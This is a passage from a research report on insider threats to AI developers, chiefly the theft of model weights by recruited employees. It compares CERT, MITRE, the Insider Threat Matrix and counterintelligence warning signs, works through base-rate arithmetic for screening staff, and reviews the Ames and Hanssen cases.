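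Part of the gap comes from how CERT sorted its cases. The 2009 model excluded insiders who acted mainly for personal financial gain, because they behaved differently, so it would have excluded many bribed employees. The 2011 version included a few who sold information. CERT puts espionage involving classified information in a separate category, and Cappelli and colleagues describe a parallel project with PERSEREC to model it. A state's recruitment of an AI engineer fits neither category well, because it uses the methods of espionage but usually targets a company's trade secret. The closest CERT evidence is the 2013 study, which includes six clear recruitments.

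Some of CERT's advice still applies to recruitment. Collins and colleagues recommend that companies consider requiring staff to report business offers from competitors, approving all consulting work centrally, and making researchers declare foreign travel. Unlike file monitoring, these rules cover the stage when a handler is still paying for harmless reports. They depend on the employee's honesty, though, and the engineer whose relatives received his payments would probably not have declared them. The rules would work better on someone who does not yet realise that the client is a spy.

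### The current guide and the newest data

The seventh and current edition of CERT's *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) sets out 22 practices for employers, based on more than 3,000 incidents. It lists national security espionage and theft of intellectual property as separate categories, alongside sabotage, fraud, misuse of access, accidents and workplace violence. The practices include watching for suspicious behaviour from hiring onwards, taking care with social media, considering risks from trusted outside parties, and following a set procedure when staff leave.

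Gardner and colleagues now treat insider threats as a risk management problem. No company has the resources to prevent every incident, so it should decide which assets matter most and accept some losses elsewhere. An AI developer could reasonably put its weights first and tolerate more leakage of ordinary documents. Gardner and colleagues also recommend positive incentives, citing CERT research in which insider misbehaviour was lower where staff felt supported by their organisation. This correlation does not prove that better treatment prevents theft, and better treatment would do little about a planted agent, but the finding is directly relevant to the disappointed employee in the Entitled Independent model.

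CERT's recent work is about how to record insider cases. The Software Engineering Institute's *Getting the Most Out of Your Insider Risk Data with IIDES* (2025) introduces the Insider Incident Data Expression Standard, a common format for information about insider incidents. According to GovEvents' *New Data Exchange Standard Eases Insider Incident Data Collection*, companies can use it to remove identifying details from their cases and share them. The standard does not provide new figures on how insiders behave.

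Sharing accounts of insider incidents could help with a serious weakness in the data. All the incidents behind the current guide ended in a conviction or a finding of liability, but respondents to a survey cited by Hanley and colleagues said that organisations had handled 72 per cent of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police. AI developers may still hesitate to contribute, because so few companies hold frontier weights that even an anonymous account of a theft could identify the victim.

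## What does MITRE's insider knowledge base record?

CERT built its models mostly from cases that reached a court. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group whose member companies fund its projects, built its Insider Threat Tactics, Techniques and Procedures (TTP) Knowledge Base from the case files of employers and security firms. It covers file copying well but has almost nothing on whoever asked the insider to copy the files.

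### Where the cases come from

The Center released the first version in February 2022. The press article *MITRE partners build insider threat knowledge base* names Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Verizon and JP Morgan Chase among the organisations behind it. CrowdStrike (2022) writes that it supplied cases from its own incident response work, and quotes Jon Baker, who directed the Center's research, as saying that without such cases the project would still be only theory.

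According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Knowledge Base* page, contributors submit cases through a secure portal. They list the insider's techniques in order, name the log or sensor that revealed each one, and add a summary and some facts about the insider. The Center's researchers then check the entry. Contributors use ATT&CK's existing techniques where they can and may propose new ones.

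The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Case Analysis* reports shares of cases but not how many cases there were. It calls a technique frequent if it appeared in more than 16 per cent of cases, moderate at 6 to 15 per cent, and infrequent below 5 per cent. Without the total, a reader cannot tell whether a frequent technique appeared in a handful of cases or dozens. The minimum would be five if contributors had sent 30 cases and 49 if they had sent 300.

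The sample also depends on what contributors detected. CrowdStrike notes that security teams find only what they train their analysts to look for, and the Center acknowledges that an insider can go undetected for years, so a case file may omit some of what the insider did.

### What the insiders did

In the first version, most insiders wanted to get data out. The second version, from March 2024, includes more cases from financial institutions and therefore more fraud. In *More Threat Informed in More Ways With More Defenders*, Sundar (2024) counts 47 techniques and 29 sub-techniques, up from 31 and 20, along with 36 countermeasures. The case data now include 22 per cent of ATT&CK's techniques, compared with 16 per cent in the first version.

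In the recorded thefts, an insider typically downloads files, often more than 500, from a shared store such as SharePoint or OneDrive. She gathers them on her own computer (Data Staged, T1074) or packs them into an archive (T1560), then carries them out on a USB drive (T1052.001), the method the Center found most often. CrowdStrike's list of patterns from the first version also includes email and cloud storage. Ding, too, gathered his material on his laptop before uploading it.

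The insiders in these cases needed no special skill, and the Center observed no privilege escalation, which means gaining more permissions than an account already has. The same page later says escalation was rare in fraud cases, so "no privilege escalation" may be slightly too strong. An AI company that watches mainly for employees who break into administrator accounts would miss people like these.

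The USB finding matters for weight theft because copying to a portable drive bypasses any monitoring of large transfers out of the network. Blocking these drives on every machine that can read a checkpoint would close the most common route in the case files at little expense.

The fraud cases are a poorer guide for an AI developer. Insiders looked up customers in internal databases, then changed their account details, paid themselves refunds or opened loans in the names of relatives who knew nothing about it. When the fraud paid out immediately, each payment was under $250.

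The Center expects to add techniques that only insiders use, but in its analysis of version 2 it puts the acts that did not involve computers under an existing code, Financial Theft (T1657). It divides them into five groups: bypassing security controls, collusion, deceiving untrained colleagues, failing to follow procedure, and physical theft. These groups are the closest the analysis comes to techniques that ATT&CK lacks. The Center's example of collusion is several employees who send all their customers to one colleague in return for payment, and it gives no example of collusion with an outsider. Failing to follow procedure includes employees who handed over the wrong amount of money by accident, so the theft code covers mistakes as well as crimes.

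### Facts about the person

Version 2 also added "observable human indicators", which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Definitions* limits to objective or quantifiable facts about a person, their job or their role. It excludes beliefs, feelings and opinions, as well as anything related to race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, age or disability.

Contributors record facts such as whether the insider had administrator rights, worked remotely, was already under monitoring or was on a performance improvement plan, a formal warning about poor work. They also record tenure, seniority, security clearance and how often people leave that role. Two contributors checking whether a performance plan existed would give the same answer, whereas CERT's researchers had to judge from a case file whether an insider felt disappointed or entitled.

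That precision leaves some relevant information out. An engineer may be furious about a lost promotion while her reviews remain excellent, and nothing on the form would show her anger. The rule also excludes national origin, so these fields can't be used to test CERT's finding that most thefts for a foreign beneficiary favoured the insider's country of birth. The exclusion is still sensible, because a company that treated birthplace as a sign of danger would risk breaking discrimination law.

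The form has no field for contact with an outside party, for payment or for a job offer. A contributor could mention any of these in the case summary or the notes, but researchers cannot count passing mentions. The knowledge base therefore cannot show how many of its insiders were recruited, even if the contributors knew.

### Motive, and what happens off the computer

According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Introduction*, the project deliberately leaves out the insider's motive and what she did or could do outside the company's systems. The Center wanted definitions that every organisation could use, although departments within one company may disagree about what an insider is. It wrote for analysts who monitor networks and already know ATT&CK. Version 1 also excluded physical acts such as smuggling out papers, but version 2 relaxed that rule.

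Another MITRE group, the Insider Threat Framework Initiative, rejects this approach. It states that frameworks for external adversaries "do not work for insider threat", because insiders hide their actions within their normal work and may never need to use a computer or break a rule. Since 2017, its behavioural scientists and security engineers have collected raw case files in a Virginia laboratory with no outside network connection. They code psychological, social and physical evidence along with the computer logs.

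The Initiative's criticism applies to the knowledge base because contributors code it using ATT&CK, a framework for external adversaries. The criticism is strongest for the months before a theft, when a recruited engineer writes paid reports at home, and weaker for the copying, which ATT&CK's codes describe well.

But MITRE will share the Initiative's framework only with vetted people who need it, so outsiders cannot check whether its method is better. For example, MITRE reports that combinations of signs identify malicious remote workers with very few false alarms or misses, but gives no figures. This problem is common in the field. *Insider Threat Detection*, a critical review, describes research that relies on experts' intuition and on synthetic or inaccessible data. MITRE at least bases the knowledge base on real incidents and publishes the coded results, though readers cannot check the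 underlying files.

### Ordinary thefts and famous spies

The Center warns defenders against planning around Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden or Robert Hanssen. It calls such people "one-in-a-million cases" and argues that they distract companies from mundane actions that do equal damage. RAND's catalogue instead starts with the most capable states and what they could do to a company that holds valuable weights.

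RAND and the Center disagree less than they appear to. RAND scores the chance that an operation succeeds if an attacker tries it. The Center makes a claim about how often such attacks happen, and RAND publishes no estimate of that. A company needs estimates of both, and of the damage.

Suppose a large firm loses $250,000 a year to 1,000 small frauds of $250 each, and also owns a model that cost $78 million to train, RAND's figure for GPT-4. If the firm would lose that $78 million when somebody stole the model, a theft with a chance of about 1 in 300 each year would cost as much on average as all the frauds. The Center's advice is right for this firm unless the chance is higher, in which case the firm should worry more about the rare thief. Nobody has measured the chance, and training cost is a rough measure of the loss, because the firm would still have its own copy and the thief might use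 the model to harm people whose losses never reach the firm's accounts.

The claim of equal damage is therefore hard for an AI developer to accept. It may hold for the data thefts in the files, which the Center does not put a value on, but not for frauds of under $250. The Center gives no count to support "one in a million", so the phrase is a figure of speech. Trained spies are also the insiders most likely to be missing from the files.

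The warning is more useful for choosing controls. Limits on copying protect against both ordinary thieves and recruited employees, so a company can start with those limits and then decide separately whether a state's interest in its weights justifies more expensive measures.

### The Insider Threat Matrix

The Insider Threat Matrix, a newer public list, includes the parts that the Center left out. James Weston, an investigator at a telecoms company who previously worked for London's Metropolitan Police, and Joshua Beaman, who founded the training company Security Blue Team, launched it in 2024. Boyle (2024) reports in *Framework for Mapping Insider Threat Launches*, published by Beaman's company, that the matrix borrows terms from policing. Forscie, an organisation independent of MITRE, now runs the matrix.

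The Matrix has five categories: motive, means, preparation, infringement and anti-forensics (hiding the evidence). Proofpoint, a security company that sponsors the project and sells insider-risk software, counts more than 800 entries. Comparing that total with ATT&CK's 200 or so techniques is misleading because the Matrix counts motives and capabilities as well as actions.

*Insider analysis*, an online guide for security analysts, says the motive category covers financial pressure, ideology, grievance, ego, coercion, and compromise by an external party. It adds that motives rarely show up in logs and more often appear in concerns that reach the personnel department. Although second-hand, this summary is reasonable evidence that the Matrix covers coercion. It does not name espionage. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service would presumably fall under compromise by an external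 party, as would one working for a criminal gang or a competitor.

The Matrix is less strict about evidence than the knowledge base. In Proofpoint's *The Insider Threat Matrix™*, Weston and Beaman say its entries come from practitioners, professional forums, investigations and their own research. A small team of experienced investigators reviews each submission and fits it to the Matrix's terminology and structure. Weston and Beaman mention no requirement for a documented case.

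*InsiderMatrix v1.1* (2021), an earlier and separate list from the British financial research firm G-Research, shows the risk of loose rules for evidence. It supports some techniques with CERT's guide and a lawsuit between Google and Uber, but for others it cites the Wikipedia page on *Office Space*, a comedy film about employees who steal from their company. Those acts may well be feasible, but a film plot is not evidence that any insider has done them.

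### One engineer in five schemes

In this invented case, a cover company posing as a consultancy contacts an engineer at an AI developer. It pays her for several market reports and then presses her for a checkpoint. She copies the files to her personal cloud storage and resigns two weeks later. The table shows which scheme has an entry for each step. For ATT&CK, the codes are the nearest matches, and "partly" means the technique covers only a version of the step. The first three entries for the Matrix rely on the summary in *Insider analysis*.

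| Step | RAND | ATT&CK | CERT's models | Knowledge base | Insider Threat Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cover company contacts her | Bribes and cooperation | Partly: Gather Victim Identity Information (T1589), Social Engineering (T1684) | Partly: an offer from outside | None | Probably: motive |
| It pays for reports | Bribes and cooperation | None | None | None | Probably: motive |
| It presses her for the checkpoint | Bribes and cooperation; extortion if it threatens her | Partly: Social Engineering | None | None | Probably: motive, if it coerces her |
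| She copies the files | Bribes and cooperation | Valid Accounts (T1078), Exfiltration to Cloud Storage (T1567.002) | Theft shortly before leaving | Staging, cloud storage | Infringement |
| She resigns | None | None | Resignation | None | Probably: departing employee |

Only RAND and probably the Matrix have an entry for the payments, and only those two fully cover the approach and the pressure. RAND puts nearly the whole story into a single vector. That is enough for deciding what to defend against, but an investigator can't use it to distinguish the dinner from the download.

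All five schemes can help at the copying step. An analyst who uses ATT&CK could write a rule to detect large uploads to private storage. The knowledge base records that insiders often gather the files in one place first, so she could also look for that earlier event. If the engineer had used a portable drive instead, the upload rule would miss the copying, and the knowledge base's finding on USB drives would be the better guide.

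CERT helps most with the resignation. It recommends reviewing recent file access, which would find the copying because she did it only two weeks before she gave notice. Proofpoint also says companies can use the Matrix for departing employees, and the Matrix's categories would let an investigator record the copying and the consultancy in the same file.

If the developer submitted the case to the knowledge base, the form would show an engineer with three years' service, no administrator rights and no performance plan, who read files with her own account and sent them to cloud storage. An engineer who took the same checkpoint to start her own company would produce the same entry. Unless the Center updated the codes, the developer also could not code the consultant's persuasion with ATT&CK's Social Engineering technique, because MITRE created that technique two years after version 2.

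### Would one joined scheme help?

A joined scheme would be most useful to people who each see part of a case. The legal department may know about undeclared consulting, a manager may know about the resignation, and a network analyst may have seen an odd upload. Proofpoint quotes the Matrix's founders as saying they wanted a common language for these departments. In the example, the upload alone might look like an engineer backing up her work, but together with payments from an unknown consultancy, it would justify a call that day.

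Proofpoint offers one figure in support, reporting that a customer cut the number of people its analysts had to review by 97 per cent by looking for related behaviour across three to five Matrix entries instead of single violations. This is good evidence that the analysts had less work. But Proofpoint, which sells the software, does not say whether any real thieves were among the people no longer flagged, so the figure is not evidence of better detection.

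The main drawback of a single list would be that readers couldn't tell how strong the evidence is for each act. The knowledge base contains acts that contributors found in their files, while RAND also accepts expert testimony and the Matrix accepts what its reviewers consider sound. In a single list, a company's leaders secretly selling access, for which RAND found no close public example, would look as well established as copying to a USB drive. A security chief with a limited budget could easily treat the two alike.

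Labelling each entry as drawn from a conviction, a private case file, a press report or expert opinion would solve much of this, because readers who want only observed behaviour could hide the rest. Sundar notes that ATT&CK changes twice a year and that mappings to it go out of date, so somebody would still have to revise a joined scheme at least as often.

Motive is harder to include without weakening the rules. Managers who recorded ideology or ego would be guessing about colleagues' beliefs, which the Center's definition of a human indicator forbids. Recruitment could pass the Center's test because it can be recorded as facts about a person: whether an outside party paid the insider, whether it contacted her first and whether she declared the work. CERT already sorts its incidents this way in the Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and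 Disgruntlement* (2019).

Adding those three questions to the form, with "unknown" as a permitted answer, would take much less work than merging five schemes. Many answers would be "unknown", because a company may not want to admit, even privately, that a foreign service recruited one of its engineers, and many investigations end before anyone finds out who paid the insider. But researchers could at least count how often contributors had evidence of an outside party.

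## Which signs do counterintelligence services look for?

MITRE's form for insider cases has no field for contact with an outside party, but official counterintelligence lists feature such contact prominently. A detailed public example is the US Defense Department's list of signs that its staff must report. Many of these signs do not involve a computer, so the list covers several recruitment steps that ATT&CK leaves out.

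### What US defence staff must report

The Department of Defense directive *Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting (CIAR)* (2011) lists 24 signs of foreign intelligence activity and another 19 that concern computer networks. The items below come from the 2011 text, although GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting (CIAR)* (2020), dates the current version to 31 August 2020. *Foreign Collection Methods* (2024), a government training aid from the Center for Development of Security Excellence, still cites the directive as the source of the duty to report.

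| What the sign might reveal | Examples from the directive |
|---|---|
| She is seeking access beyond her job | Volunteering for duties outside her normal role; excessive browsing of internal file servers |
| She is collecting material | Unwarranted work outside normal hours; unauthorised copying or use of USB drives |
| Somebody is paying her | Purchases her income cannot explain; sudden repayment of large debts |
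| She is in touch with a foreign service | Unexplained visits to embassies; short trips abroad that make little sense as holidays |
| Somebody is trying to recruit her | Favours, gifts or money that create an obligation; suspicious requests for information online |

The list of signs that staff should report includes colleagues explaining away new wealth as an inheritance, luck at gambling or a successful business. It also includes the discovery of a listening device in a secure area, which is how the Alfozan case at OpenAI began.

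Neither set of signs includes a grievance. Research on insiders describes angry or disappointed employees, but this directive does not require defence staff to report them. The directive lists the approach itself, which often only the target knows about. The only sudden change it describes in someone after an approach is an improvement in their finances. Under these rules, Gregg Bergersen would have had to report the friend who paid for his gambling in Las Vegas.

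Staff can be punished for failing to report most of these signs, but not solely for failing to report odd trips or unexplained wealth. The directive does not explain the exception. The likely reason is that colleagues can see somebody copying a classified document but can only guess at each other's finances.

The directive also uses the term "anomaly" for activity or knowledge suggesting that a foreign party already knows something it should not. An anomaly suggests a leak but doesn't identify the person responsible. At an AI company, an anomaly might be a competitor describing an unpublished training method in terms suspiciously similar to the company's own. Investigators would then have to work backwards from the method to the people who knew it.

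### Where the signs come from

The directive cites earlier orders and memoranda, not research, so a reader cannot tell how many cases an item such as odd working hours is based on. But US agencies had studied spies for years before 2011, and much of what they examined resembles the items on the list.

One source of these signs is the Defense Department's collection of espionage cases. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) covered 117 people, and Herbig's later version covers 209. Another source is the rules for security clearances, which officials called adjudicators use to decide whether to trust an applicant with secrets. The US rules include foreign influence, debts, alcohol and outside activities.

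According to the adjudicators' handbook, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol, 16 had a family history of alcoholism and seven had convictions for drunk driving. Nine drank more while they were spying, so for some of them the drinking may have been partly a result of the espionage.

The most direct source is Project Slammer, in which researchers asked convicted spies about their lives and crimes. According to MITRE's *Insider Threat Psycho-social Indicator Research*, psychologists, psychiatrists, federal agents and others from eight agencies interviewed 45 spies between 1985 and 1998. The interviews lasted 14 hours on average and included questions about the spies' handlers. The researchers also interviewed 38 relatives, colleagues and others close to 26 of the spies, so they could check a prisoner's account of himself against someone else's, which isn't possible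 with case files based on press reports.

The FBI owns the Slammer data, and little of it is public. *Turning a Blind Eye to Spies* (Harper's, 1994) includes part of a leaked Slammer report in which spies discussed clues that co-workers and supervisors could have noticed. A former counterintelligence official leaked the report because he felt the CIA and other agencies were ignoring its lessons.

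The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) states that the project aimed to understand and deter espionage. Maschke (2003), in *Project Slammer*, quotes the report's conclusion that, polygraph aside, "security procedures are not viewed as obstacles to espionage". Maschke, who campaigns against the polygraph, objects that it caught none of the convicted spies. That does not settle whether the test works, since it could deter people without catching anyone. But the interviews are poor evidence of deterrence, because everyone in the sample had gone on to spy.

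*Psychology of Espionage*, an article in the CIA's journal that draws on Slammer, identifies a dysfunctional personality, a crisis and an easy opportunity as necessary conditions for espionage. An employer can act on all three, but it controls opportunity most directly, for example by limiting who can copy a model's weights.

### The critical path

Eric Shaw, a psychologist, and Laura Sellers arranged such findings into a sequence. In 2015 Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, described four elements that lead to a hostile act:

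- **Predispositions** are what a person brings to the job, such as a psychiatric condition that affects judgement, trouble getting along with others, a record of breaking rules, or ties to people with competing interests.
- **Stressors** are events that demand adjustment, such as debt, illness or a bad performance review.
- **Concerning behaviours** are things that managers or colleagues could observe at work, such as security violations, arguments or unreported travel.
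- **Problematic organisational responses** include ignoring the behaviour, investigating it badly or dismissing someone in a way that raises the danger.

The order is approximate, and Shaw and Sellers think the risk rises as the factors accumulate. Few employees have all of them, and those who do can still leave the path if their circumstances improve or a manager handles the problem well.

An earlier paper on trade-secret theft, Shaw and Stock's *Behavioral Risk Indicators of Malicious Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, describes a case from their own investigations. A man at a financial firm was prone to angry, impulsive acts and blamed others for his problems. He had debts and received a poor review. His employer found irregularities in his trading, put him on probation and then dismissed him without cutting off his remote access. He took financial processes and client information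 to his new job and remotely deleted his old firm's copies. Ending his access on the day of his dismissal would at least have prevented the deletion, whatever his personality.

Some of the evidence for stressors comes from an unpublished 2010 analysis that Shaw and Sellers cite. In it, 78 per cent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92 per cent had one before they handed over information. The second figure covers a longer period, so it would be at least as high even if the experiences did not influence the insiders. Someone with a long career has usually had a poor review or a quarrel with a colleague.

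The fourth element is the most useful to an employer because it concerns the employer's own conduct. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company dismissed him for monitoring executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company and said its security staff had humiliated him. He had an obvious motive to blame them, but a company loses little by dismissing people calmly.

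The model fits some spies better than others. Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". Burkett's account of recruitment gives reason to doubt this, since a skilled officer can use a false story to lead someone from a small favour to a large one. Planted agents fit even less well, because they may arrive with a clean record and already intend to spy. The model includes contacts with outsiders as a risk attached to the employee, but it has no step for the recruiter's actions.

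Shaw and Sellers also suggest using the model to recruit foreign agents. A risk score could help a CIA officer judge whether a target is open to an approach. An AI company that scored its staff would therefore create a file that a hostile service would want to steal, and the company would have to guard it closely.

### How the model has changed

Shaw and Sellers conceded that the ability to predict insider acts was "not well established". Four years later, PERSEREC examined whether the Defense Department should screen all applicants for the predispositions. For its report, *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) reviewed the unclassified research and interviewed nine experts. They found solid evidence that predispositions are related to insider attacks, although much of it came from individual cases studied after the attacks.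 The report's preface calls the model descriptive rather than predictive.

Baweja and colleagues judged mass screening premature. Testing is expensive, applicants have good reason to lie, and the tests might hurt morale and recruitment. All nine experts still favoured testing more people, starting with those whose jobs carry the highest risk. They also thought that a single test at hiring was not enough, because a person's risk changes over time.

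Whitty (2018), in *Developing a conceptual model for insider threat*, studied 99 insider attacks in the UK by interviewing investigators, managers and colleagues who knew the insider. She found several routes to an attack and several types of attacker besides the disgruntled employee, including the show-off, the addict and the career criminal. Britain's protective security agency warns about staff whose loyalties change after they join, and a check at hiring would miss them.

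The model has changed since 2015. Shaw's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, which the British research centre CREST published in autumn 2024, adds mergers, redundancies and community-wide events such as the pandemic to the stressors. It also adds immaturity, in the form of naivety and gullibility, to the predispositions. The model can now account for the recruitment of an employee whose main weakness is that she believes a friendly consultant. The additions came from the experience of more than 2,000 practitioners trained in the model, and Shaw calls them useful hypotheses.

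Shaw also describes scoring tools based on the model. One takes about two hours per person, and a shorter one takes 20 minutes and gives similar scores. Screening a company's 3,000 employees once with the shorter tool would take 1,000 hours, while using the longer one on 50 people who can copy the weights would take 100. A third tool searches employees' messages for anger, blame and a sense of victimhood, which are signs of the grievance that the Defense Department's list omits. It would reveal little about an engineer who is content at work and enjoys her consulting.

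### From a colleague's report to an inquiry

Defense Department staff report a sign to the counterintelligence office that serves their organisation. If none is available, they tell a security officer, supervisor or commander, who must pass the report on within 72 hours. Counterintelligence staff then take any action other rules authorise. If the matter does not involve a foreign service, they refer it to law enforcement or the commander. They also warn the parts of the Department that need to protect themselves.

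All this depends on colleagues speaking up. In a study of attacks on financial firms that Shaw and Sellers cite, somebody else had specific information about the insider's plans or activities in 31 per cent of cases. A co-worker was among those who knew in 64 per cent of those cases, or about a fifth of all the attacks. Shaw and Sellers write that people keep quiet because they fear ruining a career or suffering retaliation, or because they think management favours the person concerned.

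The Department punishes employees who fail to report suspicious activities. When the directive came out, the Federation of American Scientists objected to its breadth in *Defense Employees Told to Report Suspicious Activities*, which argues that it in effect turns millions of employees into counterintelligence informants. The No Dark Corners approach instead relies on ordinary teams to watch over their own work. *Insider Threat*, which proposes it, calls for less specialised monitoring and more open involvement by colleagues. An AI company would probably find this easier to introduce than a duty to report, since engineers already review each other's code.

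Somebody still has to combine what different people know. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat Overview* (2017), a set of course slides, lists the departments that support an insider threat team, including IT, information security, personnel, physical security, legal affairs and the owners of the data. The US Army has a central office for this, the Insider Threat Operations Hub, which uses machine learning and other software to find patterns of concerning behaviour among personnel (West Point, 2021).

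Suppose a colleague tells such a team at an AI company that an engineer receives money from a consultancy nobody has heard of. Personnel staff can check whether she declared the work, and an analyst can check whether she has read or copied checkpoints without an obvious reason. Legal staff decide which records the team may open. If nothing else looks wrong, the team could talk to her as a possible target who may not know who her client really is.

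If the records show that she has copied a checkpoint, questioning her or cutting off her access could warn the consultant before the FBI can identify him. The company should still stop any further copying first, even if that damages the investigation, because it cannot recover weights once they have left. If she has only written reports, it can wait for the FBI's advice. In either case the team should read the records before it interviews her. Google's investigator phoned Linwei Ding before reading the records, and so missed his earlier uploads.

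Employees also need a way to report that someone has approached them. In MITRE's experiment with simulated approaches, most employees reported nothing, although they had done nothing wrong. An engineer who has already sold two reports would also have to confess to the sales. A company could promise in writing not to dismiss anyone who promptly reports an approach, even if she has replied or accepted money for harmless work. It could not promise immunity from prosecution, and it should say so, because an engineer who learned this only after coming forward would discourage others from doing the same.

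### Government powers and company powers

The table compares the US government's powers over its own staff with what a private AI company could do. The company entries are inferences from what US employers can ordinarily do.

| Measure | US government employer | Private AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report signs | A binding order, with punishment under military law for service members | A term in the contract, with dismissal as the main penalty |
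| Foreign travel | Advance notice and briefings for staff with the most sensitive access | A request, and rules about company devices |
| Psychological tests | Compulsory in some jobs | Possible, but employment and disability law limits them |
| Polygraph | Used by some agencies | Federal law bars most routine use |
| Investigation | Military services have their own counterintelligence investigators | Its own systems, offices and interviews; anything further needs the police or the FBI |

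Baweja and colleagues' strongest example of compulsory testing is the Energy Department's Human Reliability Program, which requires an interview, a mental state examination, cognitive tests and a questionnaire about psychiatric symptoms. An AI company that required the same of all its engineers would probably lose some to competitors.

Private contractors who handle classified information must also report suspicious contacts, behaviour and activities, according to the Center for Development of Security Excellence. These rules would apply to an AI company's classified work for the government, but its weights are normally a trade secret and fall outside them.

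The difference in powers may matter less than it seems, because a company can decide who gets access to the weights and can withdraw it in minutes. Government employers also do not always use the powers they have. According to Shaw and Sellers, the Army ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge Chelsea Manning and psychological advice not to deploy her. She later gave classified files to WikiLeaks.

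## How reliable are the warning signs?

Most people who show a warning sign are loyal, even if nearly every spy shows that sign, because spies are so rare. The value of a sign therefore depends on the base rate, the share of all staff who work for an outside party.

### Two recruits among 5,000 staff

A hypothetical AI company has 5,000 employees, two of whom a foreign service has recruited. Its security team combines several warning signs into a screen that flags 80 per cent of recruited employees and wrongly flags 5 per cent of loyal ones. On average, the screen flags 1.6 recruited employees and about 250 loyal ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged have been recruited. One investigator spending ten hours on each person would need more than a year to check them all.

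Reducing false alarms would improve the list far more than catching more recruits. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the screen would flag five loyal employees, and about 24 per cent of the people on the list would be recruits. If the screen instead caught every recruit with the same false-alarm rate as before, their share of the list would rise only from 0.6 to 0.8 per cent.

Another option is to use two screens and investigate only people whom both flag.

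| Screen | Recruits flagged (of 2) | Loyal staff flagged (of 4,998) | Recruits as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, 5% false alarms | 1.6 | 250 | 0.6% |
| One screen, 0.1% false alarms | 1.6 | 5 | 24% |
| Two independent screens, 5% false alarms each | 1.3 | 12 | 9% |
| Two overlapping screens, 5% false alarms each | 1.3 | 125 | 1% |

The 9 per cent figure assumes that the two signs are independent, so a loyal employee who shows one is no more likely than other loyal staff to show the second. Real signs are seldom independent. An engineer preparing a product launch works late, logs in from home and opens unusual numbers of files, all for the same reason. A divorce can bring debts, heavier drinking and a poor review. The last row assumes that the second screen flags half of the loyal staff flagged by the first, which removes almost all the benefit of adding it.

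If the company ran the 5 per cent screen every month and the false alarms fell at random, it would flag 46 per cent of its loyal staff at least once a year. In practice the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, so fewer loyal staff would be flagged overall, but the repeated flags would make the list look more reliable than it is.

A company can also screen only the employees who can copy the weights. If there are 50 of them and one is a recruit, the original screen has an 80 per cent chance of flagging the recruit and also flags two or three of the others, so about a quarter of those flagged are recruits. Screening fewer people helps only if recruits are more common in this group than among other staff. That seems likely, since a handler wants someone with access, but the handler may settle for a colleague without it who can plug in a device.

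### What the polygraph research found

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) contains a similar calculation for US government staff. Its example has 10 spies among 10,000 employees and uses a polygraph accuracy higher than the evidence supports. A setting that catches eight of the spies also fails 1,598 loyal employees, so about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. A setting that fails only 39 loyal employees lets eight of the ten spies pass.

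Unlike most warning signs, the polygraph has been tested on people whose honesty researchers could often check. The Council's committee used 57 studies, most of them laboratory experiments with mock crimes, and concluded that the test separates lies from truth well above chance but well below perfection. Screening is harder than asking about a particular crime, because an honest employee may be unsure what counts as revealing secrets to an unauthorised person, and so whether she has ever done it. The committee also thought that a foreign service with enough resources might train its agents to alter their responses.

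The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* concluded that federal agencies could not justify relying on the polygraph to screen employees, although the test might deter some people and draw confessions from others who believe it works. The Energy Department later reduced its screening from more than 20,000 staff to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

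### Ames, whose colleagues saw nearly everything

Colleagues of Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985, saw the warning signs and did little about them. The arithmetic might suggest that agencies miss spies because the signs are buried among false alarms, but that does not seem to explain his case.

Aldrich Ames earned less than $70,000 a year and paid cash for a $540,000 house. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) adds that one colleague in Rome called his spending "blatantly excessive" and another knew he had telephone bills of $5,000 a month. Ames also drank heavily, fell asleep at his desk and once left a briefcase of classified papers on a subway train.

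When the security officer in Rome raised Ames's spending with the senior CIA officer there, the belief that Ames's wife came from a wealthy family seems to have settled the matter. A subordinate searched the office database and concluded that Ames was not reporting all his meetings with a Soviet official, but did not tell any senior manager. Several managers told the CIA Inspector General that Ames's drinking did not stand out because others in the same directorate drank more.

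In 1989 a CIA employee reported Ames's new wealth, and an officer began to examine his finances. The officer had other duties, and the inquiry stalled for almost a year. The Inspector General concluded that the failure to staff it properly delayed the identification of Ames by at least two years. In 1991 Ames passed a polygraph test, as he had in 1986. The examiners had not received the results of a thorough background investigation that raised questions about his spending.

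The Inspector General thought that Ames's access, money and poor work should together have made him stand out. This is easier to say in hindsight, but here the argument was good. The CIA had lost nearly all its Soviet sources in 1985 and 1986, so it knew that something was wrong and could list who had known about those sources. A joint CIA and FBI team eventually counted 40 CIA employees with that access. If one of 40 people is a spy, the invented screen with 5 per cent false alarms would be right about roughly 29 per cent of the people it flags.

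In August 1992 investigators found that Ames's bank deposits matched the dates of his authorised meetings with a Soviet official. This match, which finally turned attention to him, was a more specific sign than any personality trait because few loyal officers would show it by chance. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

### Hanssen and Montes, who looked loyal

The FBI's Robert Hanssen showed few of the usual warning signs. His colleagues saw him as a churchgoing father of six with anti-communist views and no problem with drink, drugs or gambling. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, concludes that greed, ideology, resentment and the other familiar motives either did not apply to him or did not fully explain his spying.

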